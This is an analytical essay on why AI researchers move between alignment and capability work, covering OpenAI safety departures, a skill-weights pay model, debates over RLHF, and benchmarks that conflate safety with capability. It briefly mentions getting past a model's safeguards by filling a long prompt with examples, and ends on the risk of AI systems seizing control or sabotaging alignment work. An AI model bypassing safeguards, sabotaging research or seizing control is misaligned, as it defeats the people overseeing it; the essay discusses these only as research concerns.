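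His career shows how easily someone with these skills can change direction, and why counting such moves at a single date can mislead. In September 2024 he would have counted as a capability leader who had switched to alignment, but six months later he might have counted as someone who had switched the other way, depending on his work at the startup.

Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems before Heidecke, also went to Thinking Machines, leaving OpenAI in November 2024 to help found it. Founding an AI company involves raising money, hiring people and choosing what to build, so she probably relied on her general experience of AI at least as much as on her safety expertise. Her move would count as a reassignment if her main aim became making models more capable, but we can't tell that from her title as a founder alone.

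### Departures are not transfers

The best-known estimate of how many safety researchers OpenAI lost comes from Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024. That August he told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 remained. By his estimate, OpenAI lost nearly half of them within several months.

The people who had left included Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and Jonathan Uesato, who all wrote alignment papers that also proved useful for capability work. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI put more emphasis on products, but said he could not speak for all of them.

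The estimate is rough, since Kokotajlo gave it in round numbers four months after he left. It covers people concerned with future, highly capable systems, so it leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, but Goldman's article includes no competing count from the company.

The 14 people left OpenAI altogether. If they had all transferred to its capability teams, its safety work would have suffered the same loss, but its capability research would have gained 14 experienced people. Some may have taken capability jobs elsewhere, and others may have joined alignment teams, nonprofits or universities. Finding out how many moved to capability work would require tracing each person's next job and what it involved.

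Safety leaders continued to leave in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and cites a Wired report that OpenAI was also reorganising the teams responsible for aligning its most powerful models. Sales and product executives also left in the same period, as the company prepared to go public.

In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns about safety. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they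 had allegedly mishandled. They had warned colleagues that some new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

Their dismissal reduced the safety staff without adding anyone to a capability team. It also points to a difficulty with working close to model development. A safety researcher may need to know a model's design to judge whether people can monitor it, but that design is one of the company's most valuable secrets. The company is likely to let researchers discuss less of their work with outsiders as they get closer to model development.

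## Why would a researcher who can do both choose capability work, and how many do?

Researchers who could do alignment or capability work may find that capability work pays better, gives quicker results and brings more recognition. Some also believe it will go ahead with or without them. Others with the same skills refuse to do capability work, often because they think more capable AI is dangerous. It is much less clear how many choose each. The training programme MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, but its figures don't separate safety jobs from capability jobs.

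### What the same skills are worth in different jobs

People often lose pay when they leave an employer, even if nearly everything they know is useful elsewhere. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2009), the economist Edward Lazear argued that this happens because employers use the same general skills in different proportions. His 2003 working paper of the same title gives the example of a start-up that sells tax software, whose managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many companies want each of these skills, but few want that mixture, so a manager who leaves will probably end up in a job that uses only some of them.

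For a worker with two skills, A and B, Lazear writes:

potential earnings = λA + (1 − λ)B

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, the weight that an employer puts on skill A. If the worker moves from an employer with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂, the loss in earnings is:

(λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B)

The loss is zero if the two employers weight the skills the same way or if the worker is equally good at both. If the loss is negative, the worker gains by moving.

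Lazear's formula can also help to explain a choice between two jobs, although he was not writing about AI companies and the workers in his model move because a job has ended, not because they prefer another one. In an invented example, an alignment job gives engineering a weight of 0.6 and risk analysis a weight of 0.4, while a capability job gives them 0.9 and 0.1. An engineer scores 9 for engineering and 4 for risk analysis, and a theorist scores 3 and 9.

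| | Engineering | Risk analysis | Value in the alignment job | Value in the capability job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Theorist | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The engineer would gain 1.5 points by choosing the capability job, while the theorist would lose 1.8. A capability employer would have to pay the theorist 50% more per point just to match the alignment job. The alignment team is therefore more likely to lose the engineer, who is also more valuable to it than the theorist.

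Some evidence supports Lazear's general idea. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson measured four basic skills for each job and applied the measures to American surveys of workers who had lost their jobs. Falls in pay were more closely associated with a change in the mix of skills than with a change of industry or occupation. However, workers whose skill mix changed usually moved to jobs that required much less skill, which is very different from choosing between two good offers.

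For its summer 2026 programme, MATS gave applicants for empirical research a score that was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Machine learning engineering and software engineering made up 80% of the technical part, or 28% of the total score, and mathematics made up the other 20% of that part. MATS reduced the research score if an applicant's experience poorly matched the projects they wanted to join. A capability team would look for most of the same qualities but might put more weight on engineering. MATS used these scores to decide who reached the last stage of selection, so they don't show what an employer would pay for each skill.

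### How strong a preference would keep the engineer in alignment research?

The engineer in the example will choose alignment research only if she prefers it by more than 1.5 points. If each point were worth $60,000 a year, the capability job would pay $510,000 and the alignment job $420,000. By choosing alignment, she would give up $90,000 a year, or about 18% of what she could earn.

She might accept that because she thinks alignment is more important, because she doesn't want to contribute to a disaster, or because she likes her colleagues. But some people prefer capability work because they find its problems more interesting.

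The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Value in the alignment job | Value in the capability job | Preference needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Her risk analysis improves from 4 to 7 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Her engineering improves from 9 to 10 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| The alignment job's weights become 0.8 and 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| The capability employer pays 20% more per point | 7.0 | 10.2 | 3.2 |

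The last change makes the largest difference, but the theorist would still choose the alignment job, where they would earn 5.4 rather than the 4.3 they would earn in the capability job.

As alignment research comes to rely more on large training runs, the alignment job's weights move closer to the capability job's. The engineer can then switch more easily, but she has less to gain by switching. If the weights were identical and both employers paid the same per point, she would earn the same in either job. Similar skills therefore make the choice depend more on other things, such as how much money each employer has, but don't by themselves lead anyone to choose capability work.

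Workers in Lazear's model choose which skills to build before they know whether they will stay in their job, so their expectations also affect the choice. If the engineer were certain to remain in the alignment job, an extra point of engineering would earn her 0.6 and an extra point of risk analysis 0.4. If she thought there was an even chance of moving to the capability job, she would expect to earn 0.75 and 0.25. A researcher who is unsure about staying in alignment therefore has less reason to build the risk analysis skills that would make staying worthwhile.

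The number of employers also affects the choice. In Lazear's model, someone who can pick the better of two offers loses less by changing jobs than someone who has to take the first one. An engineer who can train large models has several companies to choose from, while an alignment theorist has few.

### From a safety team to pretraining

Nick Joseph's career resembles the engineer's. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in May 2024, he was running pretraining at Anthropic, with a team of more than 40 people. He had first heard the case for worrying about AI while interning at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and thought the people making it were crazy. After a few years of losing arguments about it, he joined Vicarious, an AI company that had turned to robotics. OpenAI's safety team rejected him twice before hiring him.

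He spent eight months on that team, mostly studying how code-writing models would progress. These models worried him because they could be a first step towards AI that improves itself. The work was aimed at safety, but it already gave him experience with the kind of model a capability team would want to build.

When the leaders of OpenAI's safety team left, most of them to start Anthropic, Joseph joined the new company because he shared their values. Anthropic had no code yet, and everyone was building the infrastructure for training models. He found that his "comparative advantage" was making training efficient. He later took over the pretraining team, which then had five people, partly because he had wanted to become a manager.

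His account fits the skill-weights model well, since he moved to the work where his skills were most valuable. But it doesn't suggest that he turned down a safety job at Anthropic, and in the company's first months there may not have been one. He didn't mention pay as a reason, although anyone who joined Anthropic that early stood to gain a great deal from its success. He was also recalling events from several years earlier, in an interview where he encouraged listeners to apply for jobs on his team.

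### Money and recognition

Richard Ngo is more open about self-interest. In *What just happened?* he says he joined OpenAI in large part because money, prestige and being close to power appealed to him. He expects that most people who joined before him cared less about prestige, but that similar feelings still distorted their reasoning. He is describing his choice of company, and someone could join OpenAI's safety staff for the same reasons.

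One commenter on Ngo's essay estimated that a capability job would very likely pay ten times his current income. He refuses to look for one because he thinks the work would make human extinction more likely. His preference would have to be worth nine times his income, compared with about a fifth of her alignment pay for the engineer in the example. He had no actual offer and was guessing, but even a much smaller gap would tempt many people. Pay can't explain every choice, though, since Google DeepMind advertises almost the same salaries for safety and capability engineers.

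Equity can also keep people at a company, because employees usually have to stay for some time before they own any shares. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, warning that AI could end humanity. He said his shares would have started to vest after six months. Other AI researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received theirs. Leaving before his shares vested makes Coxon's conviction easier to believe. But his resignation doesn't show how he would have chosen between a safety job and a capability job at the company.

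Recognition may be harder to give up than money, because nobody can see what a researcher has chosen not to do. Another commenter on *What just happened?*, a member of the research group ACS, wrote that people get almost no "credit for steps not taken". In early 2023 his group discussed giving language models a space to write out their reasoning and better software for letting them act. The group thought these were easy ways to make models more capable, so it published nothing about them and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money. He believes if it had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known.

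He can't know that, since other researchers were working on similar ideas and might have published first. But he is right that the rewards are uneven. A capability researcher can show an employer or funder a better model, while someone who held back has nothing to show. He adds that Daniel Kokotajlo won a reputation for integrity by joining OpenAI and then leaving it. Someone with the foresight never to join would have received much less attention.

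He also argues that money and status change what people believe. On this view, researchers sincerely come to believe that the work is harmless or even helpful, and few take work they consider harmful because it pays well. A third commenter objected that this isn't true of everyone, since at least one person in the same discussion had put survival before money.

If he is even partly right, a researcher's sincere explanation is weak evidence of their motives, because it may have come after the decision. As a partial remedy, Ngo suggests that people say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it when events prove those beliefs wrong or when they change their minds. A researcher who had written "I will leave if the company stops doing X" would find it harder to come up with a new reason for staying.

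### Quicker results and stronger models

Before he joined OpenAI, Joseph spent years trying to get a robot to locate an object so it could pick it up. After that, training models on code felt "shockingly easy", he told 80,000 Hours, because more computing power and some code were enough to produce a model that could program. He also said that product teams can count users and revenue, whereas progress in safety is fuzzier and harder to measure. That is an advantage of capability research for someone who likes to know whether an idea has worked.

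Poor tools can have a similar effect. Joseph has often seen researchers neglect an area they should have investigated, and turn to easier experiments, because the experiments it required were slow and painful to run. If safety experiments have worse tools, researchers could drift away from them without deciding that safety was unimportant. A company could counter this fairly cheaply by assigning good engineers to build the tools.

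But capability work is not always quick. Joseph said that most of the easy gains were gone by 2024, and that testing an idea could take from a day to several months. An alignment researcher working with small models may get an answer sooner than a pretraining researcher waiting for a large run.

Some safety-minded researchers do capability work because they want stronger models to study. Anthropic's co-founders give this as one reason they scaled up language models at OpenAI. In a newer example from Joseph, Anthropic's safety researchers found that they could get past a model's safeguards by filling a very long prompt with examples. They could discover this only because the company had built models that accept prompts that long.

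This is a better reason for a company to build strong models than for a particular researcher to do so. Safety staff can study the models their colleagues train, so the engineer in the example could take the alignment job and still have access to them. Her joining the capability team would help safety research only if that team would otherwise fall behind for lack of staff.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Joseph, also questioned whether safety researchers needed stronger models yet, since they still had much to learn from the ones they had. Joseph agreed that there was plenty to do, but he expected safety work to be better targeted as researchers got closer to artificial general intelligence, and he wanted Anthropic to be ready to use that time.

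### "Someone else will just do it"

Wiblin asked Joseph whether he would be wary of contributing to any work at Anthropic, and Joseph said no. If he came to think a project was bad for the world, he would write down his case and send it to whoever was responsible. He said that refusing to take part would achieve little because "Someone else will just do it." He similarly doubted that rivals would slow down if Anthropic disappeared.

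In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone concerned about AI risk left the field, because the remaining developers would eagerly fill the gap.

If they are right, a researcher who takes a capability job does less harm than it might seem, but by the same reasoning she also contributes less. Suppose the engineer is worth 8.5 in the capability job and the next-best candidate is worth 8.0. By taking the job she adds only 0.5. If the alignment team would otherwise hire the theorist, she adds 1.6 there (7.0 − 5.4). So the argument may reassure her that a capability job does little damage, but she would need another reason to prefer one, such as higher pay or more interesting work.

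The calculation assumes that a good replacement is available. An engineer with rare experience of very large training runs might have no close substitute, in which case her decision would matter much more. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the people most likely to have built it if OpenAI hadn't were also researchers nominally motivated by alignment, and they were using the same excuse. Each of them may have been right that refusing alone would change little, but they could have changed more by refusing together.

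### Should people build skills in a capability job first?

A researcher might take a capability job for a few years to become more useful to a safety team later. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who doubts that any company's safety plans are good enough, strongly opposes this. He told Wiblin that people should not take jobs that advance the most capable models, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. He was not persuaded that gaining skills or influencing a company's culture from within would justify the harm.

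Joseph's own job is one that Mowshowitz would presumably advise against, yet Joseph largely agreed with him about building skills. He gave three reasons.

- **The field is growing fast.** Perhaps tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, and by 2024 there were thousands. Joseph thinks he could have had more impact in 2021, although he is better at the work now.
- **The field is young.** A newcomer can contribute without years of study, unlike in physics.
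- **Time may be short.** If powerful AI is five years away, two years of preparation use up 40% of the time.

In the skill-weights model, if the engineer's time in a capability job raised her engineering score from 9 to 10, her alignment value would rise to 7.6, but her capability value would rise to 9.4. She would be a better alignment researcher, but she would also have to give up more to return.

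Companies like Anthropic set such a high hiring bar that someone who can already pass their interviews for a machine learning job could probably do useful safety research straight away.

Joseph's history partly supports the opposite case, since he learned to do machine learning research at Vicarious before OpenAI hired him. But Vicarious was working on robotics by then, not large language models, and he spent half of his working time reading safety papers while he was still there. He now tells people to learn engineering from any demanding software job or by contributing to open-source projects. An aspiring safety researcher can do either without helping to build a more powerful model.

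Joseph also thinks 80,000 Hours has steered people too much towards research and not enough towards engineering. He guessed that 60–70% of his team were stronger at engineering. Focusing more on engineering is probably good advice for anyone who wants a safety job at an AI company, because those jobs require a lot of it. But engineering is also the skill that gives people the most to gain from capability work, so a programme that follows this advice should expect to lose more of its graduates to that work.

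Joseph disagreed with Mowshowitz about direct impact. He thinks safety and capability work depend on each other too much for a simple rule against one of them. He suggested asking a company's staff how their capability work leads to a better outcome, checking the answer with safety researchers inside and outside the company, and looking at the company's record and governance.

Those are sensible questions, but many of the people who can answer them are paid by the company. Ngo is more suspicious of the exercise, which he compares to investing in a market you believe is a bubble because you expect to sell before the crash. He advises researchers to decide as if they were choosing for many people in the same position, which means asking what would happen if everyone with the same doubts took the job.

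### People who held back

In a passage quoted in *What just happened?*, Geoffrey Irving explains why he left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute. He says that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI progress. He still thinks the arguments for doing it anyway are right in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He left because of that discomfort, and no calculation of pay or impact would have predicted his decision.

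Ngo also credits a researcher known as Janus with restraint. As he understands it, Janus knew, more than a year before the technique became common, that models do better when asked to reason step by step, but did not publicise this widely for fear of speeding up AI.

Most people who stay in safety research never have to make a public decision, and staying rarely makes the news, so they are easy to overlook. MATS's profile *Joshua Engels (Josh)* describes a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team who works on post-training science and on stress-testing alignment. Capability teams also need people who understand post-training. We can't tell from his choice of team whether he rejected a capability job, never considered one, or preferred the work he was offered.

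### What the MATS survey can tell us

To find out how common each choice is, someone would have to follow researchers who could do both kinds of work. MATS alumni are a natural group to start with. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 of them answered a career survey, and MATS has broken down the answers of 106 by cohort.

Across all cohorts, the percentages imply that about 101 of the 106 worked at AI safety organisations and about 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least 81 people must be counted in both groups. That overlap could be reasonable if MATS treats a company like Anthropic as both a safety organisation and a frontier lab. But the table also lists all 18 respondents from the most recent cohort as having worked at frontier labs, which is hard to believe. MATS's written summary gives a lower figure for safety organisations, 50–80% or more,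 so the table needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Even a correct table would not show how many alumni had moved into capability work, because a person at a frontier lab might be testing models for dishonesty or making pretraining cheaper. To find out, MATS would have to ask each person about the aim of their main project.

The survey was also voluntary. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to reply, and describes the results as an upper bound on its impact. But the survey probably undercounts alumni doing capability work, because someone who had left safety research might not want to tell a safety programme.

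Suppose, for example, that a programme has 250 alumni, 120 of them reply, and two of those say they work on capability.

| Assumption about the 130 who didn't reply | Total in capability work | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|
| None work on capability | 2 | 0.8% |
| They do so at the same rate as those who replied | About 4 | 1.7% |
| They do so at five times that rate | About 13 | 5% |
| All work on capability | 132 | 53% |

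The last row is absurd, but the survey alone couldn't rule it out. The programme could narrow the range by looking up the people who didn't reply. If it found reliable job information for 100 of them, and eight of those worked on capability, the total working on capability would be between 10 and 40, or 4–16% of all alumni.

The share who move also depends on which researchers are counted. MATS also trains people in theory, policy and technical governance, and many of those people could not easily get a capability job. Suppose only 150 of the 250 alumni had the skills for one, and 10 of those 150 had moved to capability work. The share would be 4% of all alumni but nearly 7% of those who had the choice. MATS participants have also already chosen safety research once, so they may be less willing to leave it than other researchers with the same skills.

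Finally, some moves are too short to show up in a survey of employers and job titles. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that before Anthropic launched one of its Opus models, his team couldn't spare anyone for a critical research project. He asked Ethan Perez, who led a safety team, for help, and Perez and most of his team worked on it for two weeks. Joseph found it reassuring that safety researchers wanted the capability work to succeed.

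## Does hiring for safety speed up AI progress?

Hiring for safety probably speeds up AI progress somewhat. Defenders and critics of alignment research both accept that it has made AI products more useful, and useful products bring in money for building stronger models. They disagree about how large the speed-up is, whether others would soon have made the same advances, and whether the gain in safety was worth it.

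Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, explains in a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so a company that fixes them has a better product to sell. Ngo also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind because he was uneasy about safety work speeding up AI progress. Irving had hoped that the benefits to safety would outweigh this effect.

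### What Ngo objects to

In *What just happened?*, Ngo criticizes people who set out to advance alignment faster than capability, did a great deal for capability, and found a reason to approve of each step. He thinks nobody should trust them with much power until they have discussed openly what went wrong. He doesn't claim that alignment research has done more harm than good. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to judge effects on that scale.

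One of Ngo's examples is Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Its stated goal was to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that Anthropic had no such assistant to improve, so it had to build one first.

A commenter replied that the people Ngo criticises accepted that speeding up AI did some harm but thought other benefits could outweigh it, so he would have to measure both the harm and the benefits to show that they were wrong. Ngo answered that nobody can measure these reliably, which is why the reasoning is so easy to distort. He would like people to treat any argument about what would otherwise have happened as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has a record of integrity. The commenter thought such a strict rule would also exclude a lot of good work.

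Ngo makes a stronger case that people are engaging in wishful thinking than that they are causing any particular amount of harm, and an argument can be right even if it is convenient for the person making it.

Ngo also accepted two corrections. He had written that Dario Amodei was unwilling to withhold OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how models improve with size. He retracted the claim after commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. He also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had praised an early OpenAI paper on RLHF because it measured how the method fails under too much optimization. Ngo said this might move him towards thinking RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time.

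### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable.

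Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk to the public and made it easy to use when few people had noticed how good language models had become. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

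Two other OpenAI models provide a rough comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models. Both learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show what a company would have lost by using no human feedback.

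Habryka and Ngo both cite Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023. Sydney gave some alarming replies and had apparently been trained without RLHF. Habryka took the replies as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't a viable product. But the lack of RLHF was an outsider's guess. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not.

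One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about average quality and Habryka about sales, since a company's decision to release a chatbot depends heavily on its worst replies. Ngo's main evidence, that contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a much larger GPT-3, doesn't separate these effects. Beth Barnes also told him that the model had probably overfit to those contractors' tastes.

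Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone else would have developed RLHF. Habryka wrote that Anthropic was the only other capability-focused company to have built its own RLHF system, and it had many of the same people. DeepMind had also trained Sparrow with RLHF by then, but Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, helped supervise the project. Christiano thought John Schulman's team would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued forcefully against it. Because alignment researchers contributed to all these projects, we can't infer from them how long a company without such researchers would have taken.

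### Days or months?

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the two men also tried to estimate the speed-up. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, or 2–5% of the 2023 total of $200–500 billion.

| Who made the estimate | Cause of the speed-up | Time saved on the way to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
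| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or under a week if the rise lasted one year |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence, so each dollar would count three to five times as much. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between Google and Microsoft much worse. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make RLHF's share at least 4–8 weeks.

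Christiano's estimate of a "few days" covers only his own contribution. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and 0.3% of four years is about four days. He called these numbers wild guesses, and Habryka had no firmer basis for his own estimate.

Another commenter objected to the defence that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because Christiano's work on it would then have achieved little for safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a better way, can matter a great deal. That is true, but it applies to AI progress as well as safety. If his work brought RLHF forward by two years, it gave alignment researchers that much of a head start on the next problem and also gave companies a better product that much earlier.

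He conceded that the head start had been less useful than he hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models in the first place. That argument is about whom a company hires and what those people help it build, so it would still apply if RLHF had made no difference.

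### Would waiting have made later progress faster?

Christiano also argued that delaying AI progress now can make it faster later. Researchers call this potential for faster progress an "overhang". If the largest training run costs $1 billion, a company that suddenly sees what AI can do might raise ten times as much and make a big jump. The same jump from a $10 billion run would take $100 billion, which is much harder to raise.

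More generally, he thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to keeping a bad tax system in the hope that fed-up voters will reject any new tax.

Ngo answers in *What just happened?* that progress builds on itself, so an earlier start normally means more progress later. He has also seen people use the overhang argument to justify speeding up investment, algorithms and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. He no longer trusts the last plausible limit, the supply of chips, because AI has attracted so much money. By one estimate he cites, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

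Sam Altman's use of the argument particularly disillusioned Ngo. Altman had said that faster progress in algorithms would help reduce an overhang of computing power, but Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add more computing power.

One commenter thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which is about how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level. If companies build a nearly dangerous model in 2027 using most of the chips they can get, they must wait for more chips before they can build a much stronger one. If they reach the same level in 2031 with plenty of chips to spare, they might pass it within months, and researchers would have less time to study the model that most needs studying.

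This version of the argument holds if chips limit progress, but not if AI systems can speed up research through better software alone, a possibility many safety researchers now take seriously. Marks, who defends most of Christiano's reasoning, agreed that the overhang arguments look weak in hindsight. Another commenter, who once found them convincing, now doubts that delaying the boom in language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

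### What did alignment research achieve?

Marks objected that Ngo had described the downsides of alignment research in detail but assumed that its benefits were close to zero. His comments on *What just happened?* named three things that could have gone worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. Many of them write out their reasoning in words people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating why another model misbehaved. He thinks all three are probably due in large part to companies building AI from language models, which he considers safer than what they might have built instead.

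Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected, but attributed most of it to luck. Marks accepted that luck had played a part. Neither could tell how much was due to luck and how much to the researchers' work.

Companies also have their own reasons to fix faults that customers notice, so another commenter argued that safety researchers gain little by fixing them early. Someone pointed out in reply that a fault can be bad enough for a company to work on but not bad enough for anyone to stop and wait until it is solved.

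As Marks noted, engineers with no special interest in safety can do much of the alignment work on commercial models. Suppose a company would have assigned two capability engineers to make its chatbot follow instructions. If it hires two alignment researchers instead, the chatbot may be no better aligned, and the engineers are free to make the next model more capable. The hires improve safety more if they do work the company would otherwise have neglected.

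### Weighing safety against capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capability. A project that makes a model safer in some respect still fails this test if it improves the model's general capabilities even more.

They borrow an equation from the study of industrial accidents:

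risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is how dangerous something is and how often it occurs, exposure is how far people come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. Suppose a new training method makes a model half as easy to trick but able to do 1.5 times as much damage. The risk would be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was. If the model could do twice as much damage, the risk would be unchanged.

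Hendrycks and Mazeika use the multiplication signs only to show that the factors interact, so the equation can't produce a real score. Researchers would still have to decide how many prevented tricks offset a given increase in coding ability. They could easily disagree, and each would be tempted to favour their own project.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace some of this judgement with measurement. They tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

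1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

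The last step uses Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. The correlation can range from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

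The table gives some of the results. A negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowing what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used to study scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
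| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

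The way researchers calculate a score can create the same problem. Calibration means being as confident as you are accurate. Suppose one model always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another gives 95% and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second does better on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better. It gets about 0.09 and the first gets 0.21, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

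These correlations compare different models, but alignment researchers often want to know whether a method improves one model. For example, a researcher can use GPQA, a set of difficult questions, to test whether a weaker supervisor gets better answers from a model with a new oversight method than without it. Keeping the model fixed removes much of the problem. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this practice but think researchers tend to abandon it once a benchmark becomes popular.

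The results also describe the chat models of 2024 and could change as companies adopt new training methods. The study left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. And a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing useful could have one too.

### What these tests miss about people

Both tests apply to research, so they can't be used to predict what a researcher will do next. A project to make models resist jailbreaks, for example, could do well on both. But a researcher who spends two years on it also learns to run reinforcement learning on large models, build graders and generate thousands of test prompts, and a capability team could hire her for those skills. A philosopher who writes better questions about ethics might produce work that fails the benchmark test, yet learn nothing that a capability team wants.

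The effect of hiring also depends on what the people hired would have done otherwise. Suppose a company hires 20 alignment researchers for five years, and three of them move to capability work after two years and stay there for the remaining three. If none of the 20 would otherwise have worked in AI, the hiring has added 3 × 3 = 9 person-years to capability research. But if four of them would have spent all five years in capability jobs, it has also removed 4 × 5 = 20 person-years, for a net loss of 11. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate this for a real company.

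A well-known safety team may also help a company hire capability researchers. Marks tried to restate Ngo's view by imagining a recruiter who tells candidates for capability jobs that joining the company would indirectly support its safety research. Marks thought this worry made a lot of sense, but Ngo replied that it was only part of his concern and that he cared more about whether people's reasoning could resist such pressures.

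If recruiters do use this argument, a safety team could speed up capability research even if none of its members moved to capability work and none of its methods were useful there. Counting transfers would miss this effect, which might depend more on the team's reputation than on its size.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Some companies now hope to have AI systems do alignment research. Marks describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. The current generation must not seize control or sabotage the work, and must be good enough at research to be useful.

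*What just happened?* includes two objections from Ngo. He thinks that making a model better at alignment research is extremely similar to making it better at capability research, because both use the same ability. He also doubts that anyone could tell how close a model was to taking control, so the plan might seem to be working until it failed.

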